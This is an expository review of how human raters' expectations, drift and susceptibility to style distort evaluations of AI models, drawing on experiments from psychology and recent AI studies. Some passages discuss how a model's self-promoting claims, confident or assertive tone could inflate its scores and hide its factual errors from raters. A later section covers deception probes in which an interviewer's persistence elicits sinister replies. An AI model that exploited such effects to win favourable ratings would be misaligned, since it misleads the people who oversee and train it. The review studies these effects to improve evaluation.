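In AI, the clearest experiments vary what people believe about a model while keeping the model the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online and had each work with one of six models: three OpenAI GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three Anthropic Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that introduced their model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page. Another third saw the page of a stronger model from the same family (the "oversold" group), and the rest saw the page of a weaker one (the "undersold" group).

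Participants then used the chatbot to try to reproduce a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task earned $10. Before and after the session, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was, on a scale of 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, on a scale of 1 to 7.

Before using their models, the oversold group rated them 4.21 for usefulness and 5.46 for intelligence on average, while the undersold group rated them 3.96 and 4.79. These differences are 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, with larger corrections when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. They give no significance test for the remaining gap, so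 the evidence that the description still affected ratings after an hour or so of use is weaker than the evidence that it affected first impressions.

The design also makes the remaining gap hard to interpret. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so the oversold group used weaker models on average. If people had judged only what they used, this group's final ratings should have been lower than the undersold group's. A remaining gap in its favour would therefore understate the description's influence, provided users could notice the difference in capability.

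GPT-5 scored the quality of each final product against a rubric, without information about what the participant had read. The model's true capability predicted these scores (coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), but the description did not (0.14, p = 0.28). Human raters, who also did not know which model the participant had used or which description they had read, scored a sample of 54 products per task. Their scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.30, about the same as their agreement with one another. The study could have missed a small effect of the description on quality because the measure was so noisy.

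The same noise weakens another finding. The quality of participants' work did not predict how their impressions of the model changed, but their reports of whether the model had met their expectations did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales. Morabito and colleagues infer that users rate the experience rather than the output. They may be right, but a noisy quality score would predict impressions poorly even if users did respond to quality. Each participant also reported both met expectations and changed impressions within one session, so a good mood could raise both.

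High expectations can also lower a score, because they set a standard that the answer may fail to meet. On the acronym task, the undersold group was more likely to say that its model had exceeded expectations, averaging 2.37 on a three-point scale against 2.06 for the oversold group. The belief term in the score equation can therefore be negative. A rater who expects a famous model to be brilliant may mark down an adequate answer that would have impressed them if it had come from an unknown model.

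Morabito and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that preference data like those behind public leaderboards measure the management of expectations at least as much as the model. Their participants gave overall impressions of one model whose supposed name they knew, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard the paper mentions, choose between two answers before seeing which models wrote them. The result applies more directly to satisfaction surveys, product reviews and any test in which raters know which model they are rating.

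### Taking advice from a "sophisticated" system

A model's description can also change how people score something other than the model. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) put 42 university students through a practice job interview. A few days later, the students reviewed their answers alongside scores for conciseness and anxiety, which appeared to come from an AI system but which trained researchers had produced by hand. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the system with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts, and the others read that it was an advanced neural network from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles.

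The students rated six of their answers before reading the description, then rated the same six again while seeing the system's scores. Those who believed the system was advanced moved their ratings further towards its scores (r = 0.44). They also agreed more with its written advice (r = 0.33) and were more willing to follow it (r = 0.31). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system.

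These are medium-sized effects from a small sample of computing students, who could be unusually responsive to technical details. There was no clear difference in trust, so if the pattern holds more widely, asking raters whether they trust a model will not reliably reveal whether its reputation is affecting their scores.

### How a model can raise expectations

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the description. A model can also influence evaluators' expectations through its reputation, its claims about itself, the confidence it expresses and the quality of its first answers. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

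The most direct evidence concerns reputation. Morabito and colleagues showed people well-known model names with scores based on leaderboard rankings, and this information changed their first impressions. A model's past results help create its reputation, so a high score in one evaluation can raise its score in the next if the new evaluators know about it. The study did not measure what participants already thought of each named model, so we don't know how much a real reputation adds to the effect of the information they were shown.

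Self-description is different because the claim comes from the model. Its output might state that it has checked its sources, or that it is the latest version of a leading system. Neither experiment tested such claims. Raters might discount them as boasting, or the claims might affect raters more than an introductory page does, because they appear with the answers.

Expressed confidence can raise the score of the answer that contains it, which is immediate influence. It becomes an expectancy effect if a rater who has read several confident answers expects the next one to be right and scores it accordingly. The closest evidence is a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, cited by Morabito and colleagues, which found that a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it even when they can also observe how accurate it is. This evidence is indirect because a stated accuracy figure is different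 from a confident tone.

Several experiments have tested the effect of a system's early answers. Chu and colleagues describe one in which people used a video recognition system that displayed either its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first had a more positive impression of the system, while those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves. In another experiment, early errors permanently lowered people's reliance on an algorithm, while later errors lowered it only temporarily. A study of insect and spider classification found that first impressions had an effect only among people who knew the subject, so expertise may not protect a rater. These experiments all measured trust or reliance. Whether early answers also change the scores raters give to later ones is a question about carry-over.

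In RLHF, raters often compare two answers from the same model, so their expectations about that model affect both answers equally and cancel out. Expectations do not cancel out when raters score single answers or compare models they can identify. Raters who know that a new version arrives every week may also expect each one to be better than the last, and that expectation alone could raise the approval rate.

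### When the tester leads the model

Expectations can also affect AI evaluations by changing what the model does. A model can pick up cues from what a tester writes, much as Hans did from people's head movements. This is a particular risk when testers write their own prompts or interview a model at length.

An interviewer who suspects a model of hiding its aims may ask "What would you do if nobody could stop you?", return to the subject after each bland reply, and move on once the model says something sinister. The question suggests a kind of answer, and each return to it signals to the model that its last reply was not what the interviewer wanted. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, did not know the answers and kept tapping his hoof until he saw the questioner move. An interviewer who probes until the expected behaviour appears similarly determines when the model's answers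 stop.

Asking more questions can produce the result an interviewer expects, even if the wording of the questions has no effect. If a model gives a deceptive reply to 5% of probing questions, independently each time, an interviewer who asks three questions will see at least one deceptive reply in 14% of interviews, while one who asks thirty will see at least one in 79%. If interviewers ask more questions of the models they distrust, those models will look more deceptive even if all the models behave alike.

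A tester who expects a model to be capable can inflate its score by writing fuller instructions, allowing another attempt after a failure, or asking "Are you sure?" only when an answer looks wrong. Teachers similarly give promising pupils extra material and chances.

Few experiments have measured how large these effects are in AI. On the acronym task in the study by Morabito and colleagues, the oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, but their messages were shorter and built less on the model's ideas. The description may have caused this difference, but the oversold group also had weaker models on average and may have had to ask them again more often. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the final products.

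That is some reassurance about ordinary collaborative tasks, in which people could keep trying and submit their best result. It applies less to tests for deception or dangerous capabilities, where one striking reply can decide the verdict and the tester's questions may have prompted that reply.

Evaluators can apply Pfungst's method to such tests fairly directly. They can give the same model to interviewers with opposite expectations, or to some who have none, and compare the transcripts. They can also fix the questions, the number of attempts and the stopping point in advance. But a fixed script stops good interviewers from following up on unexpected replies, which is how they find things. Evaluators can explore without a script first, then check what they find with a fixed script in new conversations.

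## Why do raters' standards shift over time, and how is the shift measured?

A rater's standards can shift even when the rater's beliefs about the subject stay the same. Psychologists encountered this problem in the early 1970s, when much research on children and families relied on observers who recorded behaviours on a coding sheet. Researchers usually trained these observers until their coding matched a standard, then sent them out to collect data. Some researchers never checked the observers again, while others made occasional spot checks with a second observer whom the first could see.

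### What observers do when nobody is checking

In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) tested whether observers maintain the reliability they reach in training. They hired 18 undergraduates to code a film of three mothers and their four children, using 19 categories for what a person did and seven for how the others reacted. Two of the experimenters had already coded the whole film, replaying each passage until they settled their disagreements, and their version served as the standard. Each student trained until she matched at least 70% of the standard on two consecutive days. The experimenters then told her that nobody else would code the new footage she was given, but they continued to compare her work with the standard.

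| Day | Average agreement with the standard |
|---|---|
| Last two days of training | 78%, 81% |
| First four days of data collection | 65%, 67%, 71%, 68% |
| Last three days of data collection | 57%, 65%, 61% |

Taplin and Reid found that agreement fell by 16 percentage points overnight and then stayed fairly stable, rather than declining slowly as the word "drift" suggests. An earlier study by Reid, with a more complicated code and a median of only six hours' training, found a drop of 25 points.

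The students worked under three sets of instructions. Six believed that nobody would check their work after training, six that the experimenter would later check a random fifth of their sheets, and six that checks would happen only on days announced in advance. Agreement fell in all three groups. The differences between groups were not significant, although with only six students in each, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Only the third group showed a rise in agreement on the two announced days, with significantly lower agreement before and after them. These students could evidently still code more accurately than they usually did.

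Some of the original drop in agreement may have had other causes. Training ended after two good days in a row, and a few of those days were probably lucky. The footage also changed daily, and agreement was lower on segments with more varied behaviour (r = −0.52). Neither explains well why agreement rose on checked days in only one group.

The trainer's expectations may also have affected the students' reliability. The students trained by a professor were less reliable than those trained by two graduate students. The professor had run the first study of observer drift, and Taplin and Reid suspected that he had somehow let his students know what he expected of them. With only three trainers, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

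Observers also adapt to whoever checks their work. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, had two assessors code the same behaviour as the observers, each with a private version of the code. Wildman (1977), in *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements*, explains that the assessors deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently from each other. When observers knew which assessor would check them, their records consistently matched that assessor's better than the other's. When they did not know they were being checked, they agreed much less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either.

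An announced check therefore overstates the quality of the unchecked work, and it partly measures how well raters have learned the checker's tastes. AI developers have the same problem when raters can recognise audit items. The threat of a random check did not prevent the drop in Taplin and Reid's experiment, so scoring hidden check items throughout a project is safer than relying on deterrence.

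### Raters who drift together

Wildman distinguishes agreement, how closely two observers match each other, from accuracy, how closely they match a set standard. Agreement is easier to measure because it needs only a second rater. But two raters agree on a yes-or-no question whether both are right or both are wrong, so agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers and each gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 82 answers: 81 that both judge correctly and one that both get wrong. Some months later, after many conversations about hard cases, each gets only 75 right, but they make mostly the same mistakes. Both are right on 70 answers and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 90. A project manager who looks only at agreement would see an improvement from 82% to 90%.

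Raters who discuss difficult cases or see one another's scores will naturally settle on shared habits, even if they are careful. This is called consensual drift. *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding* describes it among people who worked in pairs to classify short videos about Zyn, a brand of nicotine pouch. One of them kept entering what their partner would probably think, and said of the process that "you start to think just like them".

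Wildman describes two earlier experiments on training observers. In one, observers who were told how well they matched both a partner and a fixed standard finished with higher agreement than observers who were told only how well they matched the partner. In the other, observers who trained one another reached similar levels of agreement to observers taught by a single trainer, but they varied more in how much behaviour they recorded, a difference that did not show up in their agreement scores.

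Matching totals can be equally misleading, because two AI raters with the same approval rate may be approving different answers. In Wildman's own experiment, people judged slides of a girl. She asked those who said "true" readily to be stricter and those who said it rarely to be more lenient. The two groups then said "true" at more similar rates but did not agree on more of the individual slides.

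According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, agreement statistics cannot establish how much rater inaccuracy there is or of what type. A second rater who has not seen the first rater's scores can help detect drift. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, a second examiner coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first examiner's codes, and the comparison revealed one observer's drift. This works only if the second examiner has not drifted in the same direction, so comparing scores with a fixed standard is better.

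### A separate severity for each period

The many-facet Rasch model, in the form introduced earlier, gives each rater one severity for the whole project. To study drift, analysts give each rater a separate severity for every period, such as a day or a week. With a single scoring criterion, the model is:

log [ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₖ

P(score k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P(score k − 1) is the probability of the score just below it. θⱼ is the quality of answer j, βᵣₜ is the severity of rater r in period t, and dₖ is the threshold for moving up from k − 1 to k. These three are in the same units, called logits.

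An answer is on the borderline between a 3 and a 4 when quality minus severity minus threshold is zero. If the rater gives it one of these two scores, the chance of a 4 is 50%. If the rater's severity then falls by 0.5, the log odds of a 4 rise from 0 to 0.5, the odds from 1 to about 1.65, and the chance from 50% to 62%. An answer that already had a 90% chance of the higher score would rise only to about 94%, so a fall in severity changes the scores of borderline answers most. Some versions of the model multiply quality minus severity minus threshold by a scaling constant of 1.7. The same fall in severity would then raise the borderline answer's chance of a 4 to 70%, so severities from different versions are not directly comparable.

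Estimating every period separately is wasteful. A rater who was strict on Monday is probably strict on Tuesday, but the basic model ignores this and may report large swings that are only noise. One extension links the periods in a chain:

βᵣₜ ~ Normal(mean βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, standard deviation σᵣ)

A rater's severity in each period is modelled as a draw from a bell curve centred on that rater's severity in the previous period. The width of the curve, σᵣ, is the rater's own drift parameter. If σᵣ is 0.1, the rater's severity moves by less than 0.1 in about two periods out of three, and if it is 0.5, large jumps are common. In simulations, linking the periods in this way made the estimates of severity more accurate, and it helped most when only two raters had scored each answer.

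The extension was also tested on real essays. Ten people scored 134 essays by Japanese students on a five-point scale, a quarter of them on each of four days, in random order. Five more raters were told to distort their scoring. One became stricter every day, one became more lenient and one swung back and forth, while the other two favoured certain scores. The model recovered the shifts of the first three. Among the ten ordinary raters, one became more lenient over the first three days, two became stricter early on and one changed from day to day. The other six shifted little or not at all.

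The drift parameter measures how much a rater's severity changes, not the direction of the change. All three raters instructed to change their severity received large values, although only one became steadily more lenient. Analysts also have to specify in the model beforehand how common they think drift is. If they assume almost none and the data are sparse, the model will smooth out real changes. A very loose assumption makes stable raters look erratic.

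Raters can also change in ways other than severity. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American high-school students take. Some raters became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale. For instance, a rater might stop giving the top and bottom scores without becoming stricter or more lenient on average.

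Shifts in raters' standards are harder to measure when the answers change too. In the essay experiment, different raters scored the same essay on different days, so scores could be compared across days. Suppose instead that raters score one model's answers in March and a new version's answers in May. If every May answer were half a point better and every rater were half a point stricter in May, the predicted scores would be the same as if neither had changed. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the model improved while the raters became stricter, or whether both stayed the same. To find out, someone has to score some of the March answers again.

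### Rescoring old work

When testing companies reuse an essay question, they give current raters a sample of essays from the first occasion and compare the new scores with the old ones, a method called trend scoring. Because the essays have not changed, a difference in the average scores can indicate drift. However, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that this difference can be badly misleading when companies choose the essays by their old scores, as they often do.

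A company may, for example, rescore equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring essays so that both kinds are well represented. Suppose that 20% of all essays are good, and that raters judge any essay correctly 90% of the time on both occasions. The first time, they will rate 26% of the essays good, but almost a third of those will actually be weak. If the company then rescores 50 essays that were rated good and 50 that were rated weak, the current raters will rate about 33 of the first group and about 6 of the second good. The number rated good falls from 50 to 39, so the raters look stricter even though their standards have not changed.

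*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the new score is 1 or 2 with equal probability, regardless of the old score. The rows differ only in which essays were chosen.

| Essays with old score 1 | Essays with old score 2 | Old average | New average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
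| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters became stricter |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters became more lenient |

The usual significance test, a paired t-test, does not protect against this error. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated thousands of combinations of sample size, question difficulty and rater behaviour. When the sample had equal numbers of essays at each old score, the test found drift far too often where there was none. It worked properly when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original essays. Donoghue and colleagues found that exact agreement, the share of essays that receive the same score twice, can mislead for the same reason. They showed that reweighting the results to restore the original mix corrects the expected values, but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests will work.

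The better remedy is to compare essays only with others that had the same old score. This requires that a second rater also scored some of the essays on the first occasion. In the example above, a second rater at the time would have called about 65% of the "good" essays good. Today's raters do the same, so the comparison correctly shows no drift. Donoghue and Sgammato repeat this for every old score and combine the results. In their simulations, the combined tests raised false alarms about 2% of the time or less and detected real changes in 75% to 79% of cases on average. With samples as small as 50 essays, they missed many moderate changes.

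The same problem arises when comparing human raters with an automated grader, or an old grader with its replacement, if the answers were chosen by their earlier scores. AI developers can recheck raters more easily than examination boards can, because they already store old answers as text and can mix them into a rater's ordinary queue. They should leave these answers unlabeled, because the observers in the 1970s experiments worked differently when they knew that somebody was checking.

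### How far scores move in practice

Raters' standards can drift measurably with little effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises an analysis by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge of a school test that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. Alongside their normal work, raters scored benchmark responses that experts had already scored. Their severity in mathematics was fairly stable over that period. They became slightly stricter on short answers in English, and on essays they became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on the quality they were scoring. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that were 432 to 582 points wide.

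Measurement Incorporated employs the researchers and sells scoring services, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The result is still plausible, because a student's final score combines many questions, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The programme also monitored its raters continuously. Its small drift is therefore evidence that a well-run operation can keep standards steady, but it doesn't show that raters stay steady without monitoring.

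Individual raters change more than these totals suggest. In another scoring programme for English tests, raters' accuracy as a group did not change over time, but individual accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Results from other fields are mixed. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found almost no change over nine months of coding matches, but cites an earlier study of athletes' behaviour in which agreement had shifted after a week and again after four weeks.

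Larger swings can occur within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites two studies of radiologists. In the first, 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops correctly cleared 82.74% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The second compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions differed more as the day went on, but somewhat less around midday, probably because of the lunch break. This midday recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. The amount of editing is only a rough guide to whether the diagnosis was right, but the timing fits fatigue.

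An average drift of one point in 500 is harmless to a student who needs to pass. But developers may have to choose between two versions of a model whose scores differ by a point or two in a hundred, and they may train on those scores. They can therefore tolerate less drift than these programmes' experience might suggest, especially if most raters drift in the same direction.

### Drift in the data that train AI systems

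Mou and colleagues also looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a public collection of human labels for 10,000 small photographs. Each of 2,571 crowdworkers sorted 200 photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The task is easy, and average accuracy was 94.9%. But 18 workers were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. If every worker had been 94.9% accurate throughout, chance would produce a drop that large in about one of the 2,571.

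Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs did not cause the decline in accuracy. Individual records varied widely. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch halfway through and then recovered completely. A few were close to guessing for most of the session, which looks more like indifference than drift.

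For quality control, the collection included ten attention checks for each worker, with a pass mark of 75%. Nine of the 18 workers passed. A handful of checks spread over a session can easily miss a lapse that lasts for twenty photographs. However, the 18 workers are only 0.7% of the total, and with about 51 labels for each photograph, their errors have little effect. Preference data are more vulnerable to such errors because a comparison often has only one or a few raters.

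Drift is harder to see when raters choose between two chatbot replies than when they sort photographs, because there is often no right answer to check their choices against. The most detailed proposal for finding it there, from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, is still a hypothesis. They argue that strain could push many raters' preferences the same way, and suggest two ways raters could become strained. Raters may do safety work with disturbing material and carry the strain over into preference work for the same contractor, or the preference work may itself include conversations about abuse, violence or self-harm. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that comfort and validate immediately and are slow to move on to advice.

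Their calculation shows why a small shift could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing of two answers. If they otherwise have no preference, they will choose the soothing answer 53% of the time overall instead of 50%. A reward model that fits these choices will give that answer an extra 0.12 points of reward. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. The strain figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

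Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk turn the idea into five predictions. The first concerns raters: the longer their exposure to distressing material, the more they should prefer unconditional validation. The other four concern the models trained on their choices:

- The soothing style should be strong on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different workforces, under different conditions, should differ most on emotional prompts.
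- Affected models should spend more of a reply on validation and less on redirecting the person.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, they should lean towards support.

Outsiders can test the last four predictions on public models, but positive results would be weak evidence about raters, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to be warm. Only the first prediction is directly about the proposed cause, and testing it requires records that developers keep private. Most of the evidence that annotators work under strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from preference work.

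### What the missing records would show

The preference data available to outside researchers usually consist of a prompt, two answers and a choice, often with a timestamp. The data sometimes include raters' identities. Researchers rarely know what a rater had seen before, how many hours they had worked, what breaks they had taken or what other tasks they had done that week.

Without rater identities, an analyst can't tell whether individual raters changed their standards or the team's membership changed. If five strict raters who approve 40% of answers leave a team of 20, and five lenient ones who approve 80% replace them, the team's approval rate rises by ten percentage points although no individual has changed. The drift models described above can't separate the two causes, because estimating each rater's severity over time requires a record of who gave each score.

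If researchers knew raters' identities but not their work histories, they could see whose standards had drifted but not why. A rater who becomes more generous in the fourth hour may be tired, may have just read a series of painful conversations, or may have warmed to the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose substitutes for these histories, such as the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of a session and the gaps between judgements. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences were stable over time after allowing for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions, or if the drift disappeared after simple corrections for working conditions.

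Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. These raters can estimate an average only about as precisely as 48 independent raters could. In this calculation, the shared conditions make the bias much harder to measure precisely, but they do not make it larger.

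Raters' standards can drift for many reasons other than a model's influence. Raters tire, get bored, learn the task, copy their colleagues and relax when the checking stops. Within a day, practice may make a rater more accurate at first and fatigue may make the same rater less accurate later. Raters drifted when people labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs and when students coded Taplin and Reid's film of mothers and children, although neither the photographs nor the people on film could react to them.

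A rise in approval over six weeks of rating one chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two groups of raters who did the same amount of similar work, each with a different model, and then scored the same fixed answers. Fatigue or practice should change both groups' scores by about the same amount, while influence from one model should appear mainly in the group that worked with it.

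## Can the subject's own behaviour change how people score it?

A chatbot's raters read its writing all day, so the chatbot could change how they score. To show that a subject has this effect, researchers have to hold the quality of its behaviour constant, find that the scores still change, and trace the change to the subject. Several experiments, most of them from the 1970s, showed that observers' records of taped behaviour changed while the behaviour stayed the same, but the influence came from experimenters and bystanders, not from the subject.

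### Feedback, praise and payoffs

In *Shaping Data Collection Congruent with Experimental Hypotheses*, O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975) had four observers record four kinds of disruptive behaviour from classroom videotapes. They labelled one set of tapes "baseline" and the other "treatment", but matched the two sets for how often each behaviour occurred. They told the observers to expect two of the behaviours to decrease under treatment and the other two to stay the same. While the observers scored the treatment tapes, the experimenter gave them positive feedback when they recorded the expected decreases and negative feedback on some records that showed no decrease. The observers recorded less of the two behaviours they had been told would decrease, and their records of the other two did not change.

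Fatigue or a general change in strictness would probably have affected all four behaviours, so the selective drop suggests that the observers were responding to the experimenter. The observers received the prediction and the feedback together, though, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. An AI project would recreate these conditions if a manager told raters that the new version should be better and then welcomed every batch of scores that agreed with that prediction.

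Harris and Ciminero's *The Effect of Witnessing Consequences on the Behavioral Recordings of Experimental Observers* (1978) tested whether seeing a person praised for a behaviour changes how often observers record it. Six observers watched taped interviews and counted how often the client made eye contact and touched their face. Both behaviours stayed at a constant rate throughout. In some tapes, the interviewer praised the client after each instance of eye contact, and equally often at random moments without eye contact. Three observers recorded much more eye contact when the praise began. Counts of face touching did not change systematically.

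Harris and Ciminero varied what observers expected across three experiments and concluded that hearing the praise mattered more than expecting a change. Half of the praise came when there was no eye contact, so an observer who took praise as a sign of eye contact would have counted too many instances. The effect is fragile, because the counts did not rise again when the praise returned in a second phase. Harris and Ciminero also warn that comparing observers may not reveal the problem, since everyone who watches the tape hears the same praise. Raters who score saved conversations could face a similar influence whenever a user warmly thanks the model for a mediocre answer.

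*Applying Signal-Detection Theory to the Study of Observer Accuracy and Bias* (Lerman, Tetreault and colleagues, 2010) separated observers' ability to recognise a behaviour from their readiness to report it. Sixty-one people recorded aggression in staged scenes between a teacher and a child. Brief feedback and consequences for their scoring reliably biased their records. A more specific definition of aggression made only a moderate difference.

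Signal detection theory explains why consequences can bias even a careful observer. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should report aggression when:

(likelihood of the evidence if there was aggression ÷ likelihood if there was none) > (share of scenes without aggression ÷ share with it) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If half of the scenes contain aggression and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, and the observer should report aggression whenever it is more likely than not. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side falls to one third. The observer should then report aggression in many doubtful scenes, although their ability to recognise it has not changed.

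Whoever runs the evaluation decides how much each kind of scoring error matters, but the subject determines how common the behaviour is. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested how observers identify blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Observers who began with feedback on their answers became more reluctant to report a blast cell when such cells were rare. Across all 25 observers, accuracy was about the same with feedback (68.6%) as without it (66.8%). An earlier study by Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of shift can persist after the feedback stops.

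A model could affect its raters in the same way just by improving. As its errors become rarer, raters who receive feedback may become more reluctant to flag the ones that remain, even if the model's style has not changed.

### The Dr. Fox lectures

Teaching offers a clearer case of a subject influencing its own scores. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a professional actor to lecture as "Dr. Fox" to psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and educational administrators. Education Week (2014) describes the lecture, on game theory and the education of physicians, as nonsensical but humorous and engaging. The audiences rated it very favourably. The researchers suggested that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned, but they did not test what anyone had learned. They had introduced the actor as an expert, so his apparent reputation, as well as his manner,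 could have raised the ratings.

Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, ran a better-controlled version with the same actor and no introduction. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, two each with 26, 14 and 4 substantive points. Unrelated stories and circular discussion filled the rest of the time. He delivered one lecture in each pair with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and the other with little of these. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test.

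| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

The lively lecture that covered 4 points was rated slightly higher than the flat one that covered 26, although the difference was not significant. Both groups scored 9.5 on the test, so the comparison doesn't prove that style can replace substance, though people often cite it as proof. Lively delivery raised test scores as well as ratings, so part of its advantage in ratings was deserved. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the livelier lectures taught students more or only made them try harder on the test.

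The stronger evidence against the ratings comes from comparing the lively lectures with one another. Cutting the lecture's content from 26 points to 4 lowered the average rating by 14.3 (about 1.06 standard deviations) when the delivery was flat, but by only 4.1 (about 0.30) when it was lively. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random student who saw the full lecture would rate it higher than a random student who saw the nearly empty one about 77% of the time with flat delivery, and 58% with lively delivery. Lively delivery therefore raised the ratings and also made them worse at distinguishing a full lecture from a nearly empty one.

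Students' motives change this result. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalysed two of the Dr. Fox experiments and split the ratings into five factors. When students had an incentive to learn, as in a real course, lively delivery raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and fuller content raised their ratings of his knowledge. Without that incentive, delivery influenced all five factors more than content did. Raters paid by the task to judge answers they will never use may be more like the students who had no incentive to learn.

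*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes how researchers showed the original video to several new groups of students. All the groups enjoyed the empty lecture and rated it highly, but when the researchers asked directly, the students did not believe they had learned much. The original conclusion about an illusion of learning was therefore wrong, though the ratings would still mislead a university that used them to measure teaching.

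Even the benefit of lively teaching is uncertain. *Instructors' expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners' prior knowledge is low* reports that an expressive manner can harm learning among beginners.

Candidates in job interviews try to control how others see them (impression management), and a relaxed, friendly manner may raise an interviewer's score. The extra points may distort the result if the job is to write software alone, but for a job greeting patients at a clinic, that manner is part of what the employer wants to measure. Similarly, a chatbot's warm tone might deserve credit in a test of customer service but not in a test of factual accuracy.

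### Assertive answers and flattering ones

Marsh and Ware's results suggest that asking about accuracy and style separately could help. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowdworkers to mark specific errors in language models' answers, but a crowdworker's judgement of one kind of error still influenced their judgement of others. Some crowdworkers saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

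Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

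Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and many places where an answer misrepresented information in the prompt, especially when the answer was assertive. The rate of factual errors they reported was 5 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious answers, 11 points below for answers written without a tone instruction, and 17 points below for assertive answers. For misrepresented information, the gaps were 8, 16 and 22 points. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in those written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer.

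This is good evidence of immediate influence, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers provided the expert judgements used to test their own hypothesis, and they could see how assertive each answer was. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Errors in assertive answers may have been harder to find for reasons other than tone. A cleaner test would use the same answer rewritten in two tones, without changing its claims.

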